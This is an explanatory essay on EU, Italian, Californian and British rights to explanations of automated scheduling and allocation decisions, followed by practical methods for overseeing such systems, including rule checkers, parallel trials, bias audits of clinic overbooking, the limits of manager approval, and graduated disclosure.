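A barista may have no legal right to an explanation of her shifts, even if the café morally owes her one. In the EU, her right depends mainly on how much the schedule affects her, whether a person really made the decision, and whether the software rated her as an individual. How simple the task is matters much less. The closest EU law comes to excusing simple tasks is the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural ones, which doesn't cover software that evaluates people.

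### When software decides alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It bans them unless they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them with safeguards, or she explicitly consents. If the exception is a contract or consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

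The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has made it harder to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman whose loan application failed after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

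The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that any narrower reading would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

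Lawyers disagree about how broadly this applies. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, questions whether a score is a decision at all, and points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do. The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly", and a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq asks what the phrase means in practice. The number of changes a person makes to a proposed schedule doesn't alone show who made the decision. Suppose software proposes 200 shifts a week and a café manager changes two of them. She made the decision if she considered every shift and agreed with the other 198, but the software probably made it if she changed two because staff complained and never looked at the rest.

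In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, showed her a score that suggested her credit was very good and told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

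The Court found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in a paper that no such right exists. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

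This suits scheduling software fairly well. A café would do much to satisfy the Court by giving a barista a plain account of the staffing rules, the wage objective and the entries the software used for her, provided the account also explained her own result. Giving her only the equations or the solver's record of discarded branches would not satisfy the Court.

The Court suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Huang and Grote's objection still applies, because a company can mention a harmless factor and leave out an improper one.

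An explanation can also reveal a colleague's leave or a vendor's trade secret. The Court ruled that the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country may not have a general rule, like Austria's, that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

Neither ruling was about a roster, and it is unclear when a shift affects somebody "significantly". The €10 phone contract might suggest a low threshold, but nobody asked the Court whether losing it was serious enough. One unwanted Sunday shift probably isn't a significant effect, but losing half of a week's paid hours might well be.

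### Italy's teachers

In 2015 an Italian law authorised a mass hiring of schoolteachers, and the education ministry used a program to assign them to posts. The law required the ministry to go through the provinces in each teacher's order of preference and, within each province, through the types of post she preferred. At least as the law describes it, this is close to a low-complexity task.

A group of upper-secondary teachers on the lists in Puglia received offers that September. They complained that the program had assigned them to subjects and school levels they had never taught, in provinces far from home. Weeks later, in the next phase of the same plan, teachers who ranked below them got the jobs they had asked for in their home province. The ministry gave no reasons, and the higher-ranked teachers said no official had looked at their individual cases.

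The teachers lost in the lower court in 2016. On appeal, an interim order in August 2017 required the ministry to look again for suitable local posts without relying on the computer's automatic results. By the 2018–19 school year, the teachers were working in upper-secondary schools. Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), issued the final ruling, judgment no. 2270, in 2019.

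The judges wanted to encourage automation for standardised procedures with many applications, verifiable data and no discretion, because it saves time and keeps out careless or dishonest officials. But they held that a program's rule is still an administrative rule written by people, so it must be *conoscibile*, or knowable. People must be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, what it gives priority to and which data it uses. The formula must also come with an explanation that states it as a legal rule citizens and judges can read.

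The ministry failed that standard because nobody could tell how the program had assigned the posts. The court considered this enough by itself to invalidate the procedure. The results also seemed to conflict with the law's rule on preferences.

Some of the reversals could have come from the phases rather than from a fault in the program. Suppose a teacher with 80 points ranks first when the only vacancy in her subject is in Milan. A few weeks later the ministry creates a new post in Bari, and a teacher with 60 points takes it because the first teacher already has a job. The combined result reverses the ranking even though each phase follows it. The judgment does not record whether this happened. Without knowing the program's rule, the teachers could not tell whether they had found a bug, a bad design or an unlucky but lawful result.

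The ministry made the simple-task argument almost explicitly in a second case, about a program that handled teachers' transfers in 2016. It said the algorithm was just a mathematical version of its own directives. The Consiglio di Stato rejected this in judgment no. 8472 (2019) because the ministry had assumed the software matched the law, when it had to prove and explain that it did. The judges also rejected vendors' confidentiality as a defence, reasoning that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

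The teachers in the first case had also proved specific breaches of the law, but the lack of transparency was enough on its own in the second. The lower court had objected to leaving the whole procedure to an algorithm. The Council of State, however, saw no reason to exclude algorithms even from discretionary decisions, as long as an official can check the result and confirm or overrule it.

These judgments rest largely on the duties of public administration, so an Italian café owner doesn't have to meet the same standard. But for a public body, opacity is harder to defend when the rule is simple, because a ministry can write such a rule down in full and publish it.

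### Deliveroo's booking system

Deliveroo's booking system in Italy also followed a fairly simple rule. Each Monday, riders could book delivery sessions for the following week, but those with better statistics could book first. A rider who had been in all three groups told the court roughly how many hours he could get in each:

| Booking opened | Who could book | Hours the rider could book |
|---|---|---|
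| 11:00 | The 15 per cent with the best statistics | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25 per cent | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | One or two, sometimes none |

Two figures determined a rider's group. "Reliability" fell when she booked a session but didn't log in from inside the delivery zone within the first 15 minutes. "Participation" counted how often she was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday.

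Three trade unions sued Deliveroo because it penalised riders who missed a session to go on strike as much as riders who simply didn't turn up. Deliveroo replied that a striking rider could log in and refuse every delivery. In its order of 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna answered that riders had to travel to the delivery zone to log in, so a striker would have had to turn up for work to avoid the penalty.

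The parties also disagreed about whether cancelling less than 24 hours ahead hurt a rider's statistics. Deliveroo denied it, but its website warned that it could, and the rider testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him into the last group. The company never disclosed how it calculated the figures. The court held that Deliveroo had to prove how the calculation worked, so its secrecy weakened its defence.

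Deliveroo said that it did not know, and did not want to know, why a rider missed a session. But its own witness said that staff could restore a rider's statistics if an accident had kept him from working consecutive shifts or if the app had crashed. The judge concluded that the company could take reasons into account when it wanted to, and had chosen to ignore strikes, illness and the care of sick children.

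The court found *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It ordered Deliveroo, which had already dropped the system that November, to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling. *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, a summary on the labour-law site IREL, calls the discriminatory algorithm "Frank", but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a different program, which assigned orders and was unrelated to the statistics.

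The article *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), which calls the order probably the first in Europe on algorithmic discrimination, discusses whether the discrimination was direct. The difference matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination more easily, by showing that it used appropriate and necessary means to pursue a legitimate aim. Deliveroo's discrimination was arguably direct, since the company had decided which absences to excuse. But it treated strikers no worse than people who missed a session for no good reason, which supports the court's view that the discrimination was indirect.

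Even if Deliveroo had published the entire formula, and riders had known exactly how much striking would count against them, the rule would still have been unlawful.

Riders are also gaining a right to explanations under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states were required to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must tell workers what kinds of decisions their software makes or supports, including decisions about access to work, as well as the main factors it considers and how much each counts. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision the software made or supported. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

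The directive applies even if a manager approves the software's choices, because it is not limited to solely automated decisions. But it covers only digital labour platforms, which organise work for customers at least partly online, so it does not cover an ordinary café that buys rostering software. If a country has missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a rider there generally cannot rely on it against a private company until the country does so.

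### The AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks

The AI Act of 2024 regulates systems mainly according to their purpose, whereas the GDPR's rules depend on the decision being made. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including software meant to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Companies that make or use high-risk systems have extra duties, such as documentation and human oversight.

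Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk to people, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions. The system must also be limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, looking for patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. *Profiling* means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her reliability or her performance at work.

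*Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft guidelines, an assistant that only arranges job interviews and a program that optimises desk bookings are not high-risk, but a shift scheduler that allocates work by punctuality and ratings is high-risk. The same solver could run all three, and its search would be equally hard to follow in each. The shift scheduler differs because it uses data about how people behave and its results affect their income and careers.

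According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, having a person make the final decision does not by itself change the classification. However, the guidelines are not binding, and another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, which the law firm Cuatrecasas describes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), postponed them when it took effect in July. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

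Article 86 of the Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems on the list. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must explain what part the software played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if the software didn't decide alone.

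The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. It sits in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. For now, a worker has a safer claim under the GDPR.

Many schedulers may fall outside the Act, because it applies only to an "AI system", which infers from its inputs how to produce an output. The Act is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Solvers are hard to classify, because people write the rules and objective but the solver produces the schedule. Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some established optimisation methods but don't settle the status of every solver. A forecasting model trained on past sales is much more likely to count as AI.

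### Four systems under EU law

The Act's categories and the GDPR's conditions give different answers for four systems that all do roughly the same kind of work:

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Right to an explanation under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | No, in its usual form | Rarely |
| Roster built on forecast demand | Probably not | Only if the software in effect decides and the worker loses something significant |
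| Roster that uses worker scores | Yes | Yes, under the same two conditions, which it is more likely to meet |
| Allocation of public posts | Yes, if the software counts as AI | Yes, if no official really makes the decision |

A **class timetable** is not on the list. The education entries cover admitting or assigning people to schools, judging their learning or level, and watching for cheating in exams, so software that assigns pupils to schools can be high-risk, but assigning them to rooms isn't covered. A timetable also allocates work to teachers, normally by subject and availability. If a head teacher added a score for each teacher's classroom performance, the timetable would be on the list. Under the GDPR, moving a music lesson to Wednesday will seldom affect anyone significantly, though a teacher who lost half her paid hours would have a stronger claim.

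A café with a **roster built on forecast demand** does not allocate work by behaviour or traits if it uses expected customer numbers to decide how many baristas it needs, and then fills the shifts by availability. This is open to dispute, because the same entry in Annex III also covers decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions. A barista without guaranteed hours could argue that the roster sets her pay. Her employer could reply that the roster applies her contract and doesn't change its terms. The employer probably has the better argument, but no court has settled the question.

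A **roster that uses worker scores** is the clearest case. It closely matches the Commission's example of a high-risk shift scheduler, and it does not qualify for the exemption because it profiles workers. Buying the scoring and roster programs separately would not change this, because under the draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, linked AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. *OQ v Land Hessen* supports the same conclusion under the GDPR, since a manager who gives the best shifts to the workers with the highest scores draws strongly on those scores.

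The **allocation of public posts** shows how little complexity affects whether the law requires an explanation. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that uses test scores and vacancies to decide where civil servants are placed. But a program that only sorts teachers by published points, under rules that officials wrote in full, may not count as AI, so the AI Act might not apply to it. In Italy it would still have to be knowable, and the GDPR would still apply if no official made the decision, because a posting has legal effects. A law could authorise the automation, but only with safeguards for the people it affects.

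### The same roster in California and Britain

California's rules on automated decision-making technology are closer to the GDPR than to the AI Act. The state's privacy regulator issued them under California's consumer privacy law. They cover technology that processes personal information and wholly or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education and employment. Employment decisions include how an employer assigns work. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

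A worker will then be able to ask why the business used the software, how its logic applied to her and what the outcome was, though the business can withhold trade secrets. The business may refuse to let her opt out if it uses the software only to assign work or set pay, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This comes close to a rule that software may make these decisions if it performs well, but that the business must still explain them.

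A manager's review also exempts a roster more easily in California than under the CJEU's ruling. California's rules do not apply if the manager knows how to interpret the roster, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change it. The rules cover only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million, so they would not normally cover a single café or a public school.

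Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. An employer can now generally let software alone make a significant decision without relying on one of the old exceptions. It must tell the worker about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a person step in if she asks. A decision counts as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved, so a roster that a manager approves without reading would probably still count.

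British courts may take account of the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling but do not have to follow it, so there is some doubt about how full an explanation a British barista could demand. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. A fully automated roster that relied on her medical records would face stricter conditions than one that used only her availability, even if both gave her the same shift.

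## How can an opaque scheduling or allocation system be overseen?

Legal rights mostly help people after a schedule has affected them. An organisation can catch many problems earlier, without following the solver's search, by inspecting the rules given to the solver, the schedule it produces, and how that schedule affects the people on it.

### Before anyone relies on the software

Oversight starts with writing down the software's rules and aims, with help from the people whose time it will arrange. A barista can point out that two trainees shouldn't open the café alone, and a bus driver knows how long it takes to secure a wheelchair. Writing down the aims also exposes disagreements, such as whether a clinic should minimise the total waiting time or the longest wait.

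Researchers who design such systems often don't justify the algorithm's aim or check for bias. In *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023) reviewed 75 papers, most of them about healthcare. Only 32 per cent gave any ethical basis for the algorithm's aim, such as experts' preferences or published guidelines, and only three papers (4 per cent) checked for bias. Among the papers that reported waiting times, the average improvement over the existing system was 49 per cent. A hospital could therefore find plenty of evidence that these algorithms shorten the average wait, but very little about which patients benefit.

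The list will probably be incomplete, but a separate program can then use it to check every schedule. For the café's twelve Sundays, a spreadsheet can do this.

Whoever writes the checker should work from the written list, not the solver's code. Suppose the list bans closing one night and opening the next morning, but the vendor's engineer defined "closing" as finishing after 11 p.m. The solver could then roster a barista to finish at 10.45 p.m. and open at 6 a.m., and a checker that copied the engineer's definition would miss the violation. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, similarly notes that agreement among several versions from one AI model family is not independent evidence. Even a well-written checker can't catch a rule missing from the list or an error in a staff record, though letting workers see their own records helps expose such errors.

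The next step is to run the software alongside the old method for a few weeks. The manager makes the roster as usual, the software makes a second one that nobody follows, and she compares the two. Suppose they differ on 30 shifts, and lower wages explain 24 of these differences. Each of the other six may come from a habit of hers or from a rule she never wrote down.

*Performance, Opaqueness, Consequences, and Assumptions* (Biecek, 2022) recommends setting the minimum useful performance in advance, because people who have spent a long time on a model are tempted to use it even if it is weak. The café might decide that the software must save at least $100 a week without giving anyone more weekend shifts than before. But a trial on paper cannot show how people will react. Baristas may change the hours they offer once the software's roster takes effect, and patients who wait too long may stop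 coming.

The organisation should introduce the software in stages and keep a fallback. A café chain might start with two cafés, preferably including a difficult one, because software that works in two quiet, fully staffed cafés may not work in a busy one near a stadium. The fallback works only if someone can still make a roster by hand from current records, and if the chain has agreed in advance who can order the return to manual rostering. Louisville planned a small trial of its school bus plan but dropped the trial. Even a trial can miss problems of scale, because testing a few schools with their own buses would not show how one late bus delays the next school.

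### What an average can hide

Once the software is in use, someone needs to compare how its burdens fall on different people and groups. Suppose a clinic aims for an average wait of no more than 15 minutes, and an auditor examines 1,000 appointments:

| Group | Patients | Average wait | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 200 | 18 minutes | 3,600 minutes |
| Larger group | 800 | 10.5 minutes | 8,400 minutes |
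| Everyone | 1,000 | 12 minutes | 12,000 minutes |

The clinic meets its 15-minute target overall, but the smaller group waits an average of 18 minutes, 71 per cent longer than the larger group. If the larger group's wait stayed the same, the smaller group's average could rise to 33 minutes and the clinic would still meet its target overall.

The auditor then has to find the cause. Suppose patients in double-booked slots wait 28 minutes on average and everyone else waits 8, whichever group they belong to. The averages in the table would result if 100 patients from each group had double-booked slots, which is half of the smaller group but an eighth of the larger one. An auditor who compared the groups only within each kind of slot would find no gap. If the clinic had assigned the double-booked slots at random, both groups would have waited about 12 minutes.

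If individual waits have a standard deviation of ten minutes, the gap between groups of 200 and 800 patients has a standard error of about 0.8 minutes, so a gap of 7.5 minutes is almost certainly not due to chance. In a small clinic with groups of four and 16, the standard error is 5.6 minutes, so the same gap could be due to chance, and the clinic would need several more weeks of records to tell.

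An audit also finds gaps only between the groups it compares, and many organisations don't record income or race. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* shows how postal code data can help when such records are missing. Researchers at SickKids, a children's hospital, studied 42,795 patients, partly using data about their postal codes, such as the share of single caregivers. They found that income and the number of caregivers were related to both missed appointments and waits of more than an hour. Because a postal code describes a neighbourhood, not a family, this kind of audit can miss a gap between neighbours.

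In a café with ten workers, a yearly count of each person's Sundays and late shifts is more useful than group averages, because Ana would stand out immediately.

### Overbooking the patients most likely to miss

A real appointment system can produce the pattern in this audit without any information about race. Clinics lose time when patients don't turn up, so some book two patients into one slot. In *predictive overbooking*, a forecast estimates each patient's chance of turning up, and a solver uses these estimates to build the day's schedule. The solver minimizes a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

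*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with five patients and four half-hour slots. Patient *a* has the first slot, *d* and *e* share the second, *c* has the third and *b* has the fourth. Patients *c*, *d* and *e* are Black, and the forecast gives them lower chances of turning up.

Suppose *c*, *d* and *e* each have a 60 per cent chance of turning up, *a* and *b* each have a 90 per cent chance, and every appointment takes the full half hour. If *a* and *b* shared a slot, both would turn up 81 per cent of the time, compared with only 36 per cent for *d* and *e*, so the solver gets a better result by double-booking *d* and *e*. But when both come, one of them waits half an hour and so does *c*. If they turn up, *d* and *e* each wait nine minutes on average, *c* nearly eleven, *b* about six and a half, and *a* none.

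Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, measured the effect with data from a large specialty clinic. Jercich, in *Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*, puts the data set at about 40,000 appointments. State-of-the-art scheduling made the Black patients in it wait about 30 per cent longer than the others. Samorani and colleagues then tried several changes, two to the forecast and two to the objective. Shanklin and colleagues summarise the results:

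| Change | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Assume everyone is equally likely to turn up | None | 14% |
| Remove socio-economic data from the forecast | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing socio-economic data still left a gap between racial groups because patients' past absences correlate with race. Keeping the forecast of missed appointments and changing the scheduling objective worked best. An overseer can read and question that objective without knowing how the system searches for a schedule.

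INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) quotes the researchers as saying that this works without harming efficiency. A 1 per cent loss is small, but the figure comes from one clinic's data and may differ elsewhere. The clinic also has to record patients' race and use it in scheduling, which some will be reluctant to do. Shanklin and colleagues note that American law regulates the use of race in hiring, lending and housing, but not in healthcare.

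Another option is to guarantee each patient a maximum wait in advance, using a method like the one described in *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024). This makes the limit on waiting a hard constraint instead of a goal in the objective, and the clinic can compare the guaranteed maximum with the waits it records.

A clinic can also use the forecast to offer patients help instead of to overbook. According to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* (Becker's Hospital Review), researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a vendor's no-show predictor before launch and found that its inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. They rebuilt it without personal information, but worried that past absences might still reflect things like being unable to take time off work, so they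 used the predictions only to offer help. In the 12 clinics that adopted the tool, no-show rates fell by an average of 9 per cent from the year before, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that was due to the predictions.

Clinics still have good reasons to overbook. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites research in which modest overbooking reduced unmet demand, and individual predictions worked better than one overbooking rate for everybody. But a forecast can look accurate partly because the schedule based on it drives patients away. A patient who waits an hour in a double-booked slot may skip her next appointment, which lowers her predicted chance of turning up and makes her more likely to be double-booked again.

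### Why a manager's approval is not enough

Many organisations respond to worries about opacity by having a person approve each result. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

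Later evidence supports this. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a study of 27 radiologists in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

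Reviewers can also check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A café manager who only counts the staff on each shift would make the same mistake and approve Roster B.

Other overseers see the problem but have no power to fix it. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or operation. The company called it a "care-support tool", but managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of its predictions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight".

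There is still a case for keeping people involved. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that experienced people notice morally important details that nobody could write down as rules, and that training this judgment can make the use of opaque systems more responsible. Its main examples are military, but a manager may likewise sense that a barista is close to exhaustion. The paper also treats judgment as a finite resource, which is a reason to let a program count Sunday shifts and save the manager's attention for what the program can't check.

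It is hard to say how often managers miss errors in real schedules, because most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). But there is some evidence that showing reviewers the relevant facts helps. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a set of legal requirements. They worked faster and made up to 62 per cent fewer errors on a requirement when software cited the evidence for each one. Scheduling software could similarly show a manager each worker's recent Sunday shifts and requests next to the roster she is approving.

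The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that reviewers need a limit on their workload and the authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also says they should sometimes make decisions without the software to maintain their skill, and that a second person should independently review cases where the decision has serious effects.

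The checklist also recommends planting errors to see whether reviewers find them. Suppose a café chain plants 20 errors in draft rosters over three months, and a manager finds five of them. She also corrects three real errors. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 12, and she missed about nine. Before staff see each roster, the chain has to remove any planted errors she missed.

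*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) suggests another test, which works even when nobody knows the right answer. The test is whether reviewers decide differently about the same person when an algorithm gives them a different score. For example, a chain could show some managers Roster A and others Roster B. If nearly all of them approve whichever roster they see, their approval is no evidence that the Sundays are fairly divided.

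### Overrides, complaints and appeals

A log of overrides and complaints can reveal problems that no single reviewer sees. If the manager moves Eve off the opening shift every Monday, the software is probably missing a rule about Eve's mornings. The EDPS treats frequent intervention as a sign of faulty design and would keep such a system out of use until somebody fixes it. A low number of overrides is harder to interpret, because the rosters may be good or the manager may have stopped reading them.

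Complaints also fail to reveal errors when the people affected don't complain. According to a lawsuit that Cofone cites, about nine in ten of the nH Predict denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, there would be fewer than 20 appeals and at most about 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other denials may be lower than nine in ten. But if even one in ten of them was wrong, nearly 1,000 mistakes would have gone uncorrected.

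An overseer should therefore also check a random sample of results that nobody has questioned. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if the AI flagged every error it could detect, and 17 did if it flagged 60 per cent of them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 met the target in the first case and 25 in the second. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but ordinary reviews made the results less sensitive to how well the AI flagged errors.

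An appeal needs to reach someone who can change the result. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. In a café, the person hearing the appeal must be able to move a shift, and should ask the worker who would take it before agreeing.

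Finally, the organisation should decide in advance what will trigger a new review. Software updates, new rules and large changes in staffing are obvious triggers, but results can be triggers too. The clinic in the audit might investigate whenever a group of at least 100 patients waits 20 per cent longer than everyone else for two months in a row, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. This threshold would miss a steady gap of 15 per cent, so the clinic still needs a regular review, perhaps once a year.

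### What to disclose, and to whom

Companies often resist disclosure as if the only choice were between publishing their code and revealing nothing. Cofone proposes graduated disclosure, in which different audiences get different information. For a scheduling or allocation system, it might look like this:

| Audience | What they should get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The rules, the objective and its weights, known failures, error rates by group, notice of updates | Decide whether to use the system and when to override it |
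| Decision subject | The rules in plain language, her own data, the main reasons for her result, how to appeal | Plan, correct her record or object |
| Auditor | Full schedules, data, logs and test results, with code under a confidentiality agreement if necessary | Repeat the checks and look for gaps |
| Public, if a public body runs it | Results by group, numbers of appeals and reversals, who is responsible | See whether something needs investigating |

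A nursing home can notice that refusals have doubled without seeing the solver's code. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict. Patients and regulators lacked these figures, which the company had all along.

The risk that people will game a system they understand is one reason given for secrecy, but Cofone argues that the risk is real only if people can change what the system measures, can do so easily, and don't actually improve by doing so. A patient who starts keeping appointments to get better slots is doing what the clinic wants. A barista who falsely marks herself "unavailable" on Saturdays meets all three conditions, so the café has more reason to worry. But it could limit how many Saturdays each person can block, which would protect the roster without keeping the rule secret.

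Privacy is a more serious problem in small groups. If only two of a café's staff are over 60, each can use a published average for that group to calculate exactly how many late shifts the other worked. An auditor can see such figures while the staff get a broader summary.

### Questions to ask before choosing a system

Several published lists of questions can help an organisation plan its oversight at different stages. Biecek's list is for people about to build a predictive model. It includes questions about how to measure performance, what result should raise an alarm after launch, who needs an explanation and how detailed it should be. It also covers who could be harmed by wrong predictions, whether past data will still resemble the future, and how the model will affect future data. Considering that last question might have led a clinic to notice that bad appointment slots can cause absences.

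Cofone's questions for buyers start with what the system optimises and whether the buyer wants the same thing, then cover error rates for different groups. If the vendor won't answer, the buyer should ask exactly what harm an answer would do. The EDPS checklist is most useful once the system is running, because most of its questions are about the people who supervise the system.

A café or school would do best to start with Cofone's question about the objective, since changing the objective made the biggest difference in the overbooking study. Biecek's questions concern prediction, so for schedules it would also need to ask which rules nobody has written down. Buyers should also ask how much checking a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had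 to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

### What a small organisation can leave out

All this takes time, and a café has no audit department. Suppose its manager's time costs $24 an hour and each of its ten baristas earns $18. A rough budget for the first year might be:

| Step | Time | Cost | If mistakes are cheap and reversible for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
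| Agree on rules and aims | One-hour meeting of all 11 | $204 | Keep a short list |
| Build a checking spreadsheet | 5 hours | $120 | Keep, unless errors are obvious at a glance |
| Make the old roster as well for four weeks | 8 hours | $192 | Drop |
| Count each person's burdens monthly | 6 hours | $144 | Drop for one-off results, keep for repeated ones |
| Log overrides and complaints | 5 minutes a week | $104 | Keep complaints only |
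| Hear appeals | 4 hours | $96 | Handle informally |
| Review after changes | 2 hours | $48 | Wait for a complaint |

The total is $908. If the software saves the café $200 a week compared with a simple rotation, the savings cover this in less than five weeks. If it saves only $15 a week, or $780 a year, the oversight costs more than the software saves, and the café would be better off with the rotation.

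A single café can't introduce the software in stages, but it can keep last month's roster as a fallback. A group of cafés or schools could share the cost of one checking program, as long as someone other than the vendor writes it.

The EDPS accepts that lower risks may justify lighter oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every case becomes rubber-stamping when there are many cases, and recommends individual review mainly for high-value cases and vulnerable people. A café could accept ordinary shifts after the automatic check and have the manager look closely at short-notice changes and at anyone whose hours fall sharply.

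A family photo album needs almost none of these steps, because whoever sees a wrong label can correct it. A school can skip the parallel run and formal appeals for a draft timetable, since teachers can object before term starts. For a weekly café roster, the monthly count of who works the unpopular shifts should be the last step dropped, because it costs only $12 a month and is the most likely to reveal that the same barista has worked every other Sunday since spring.
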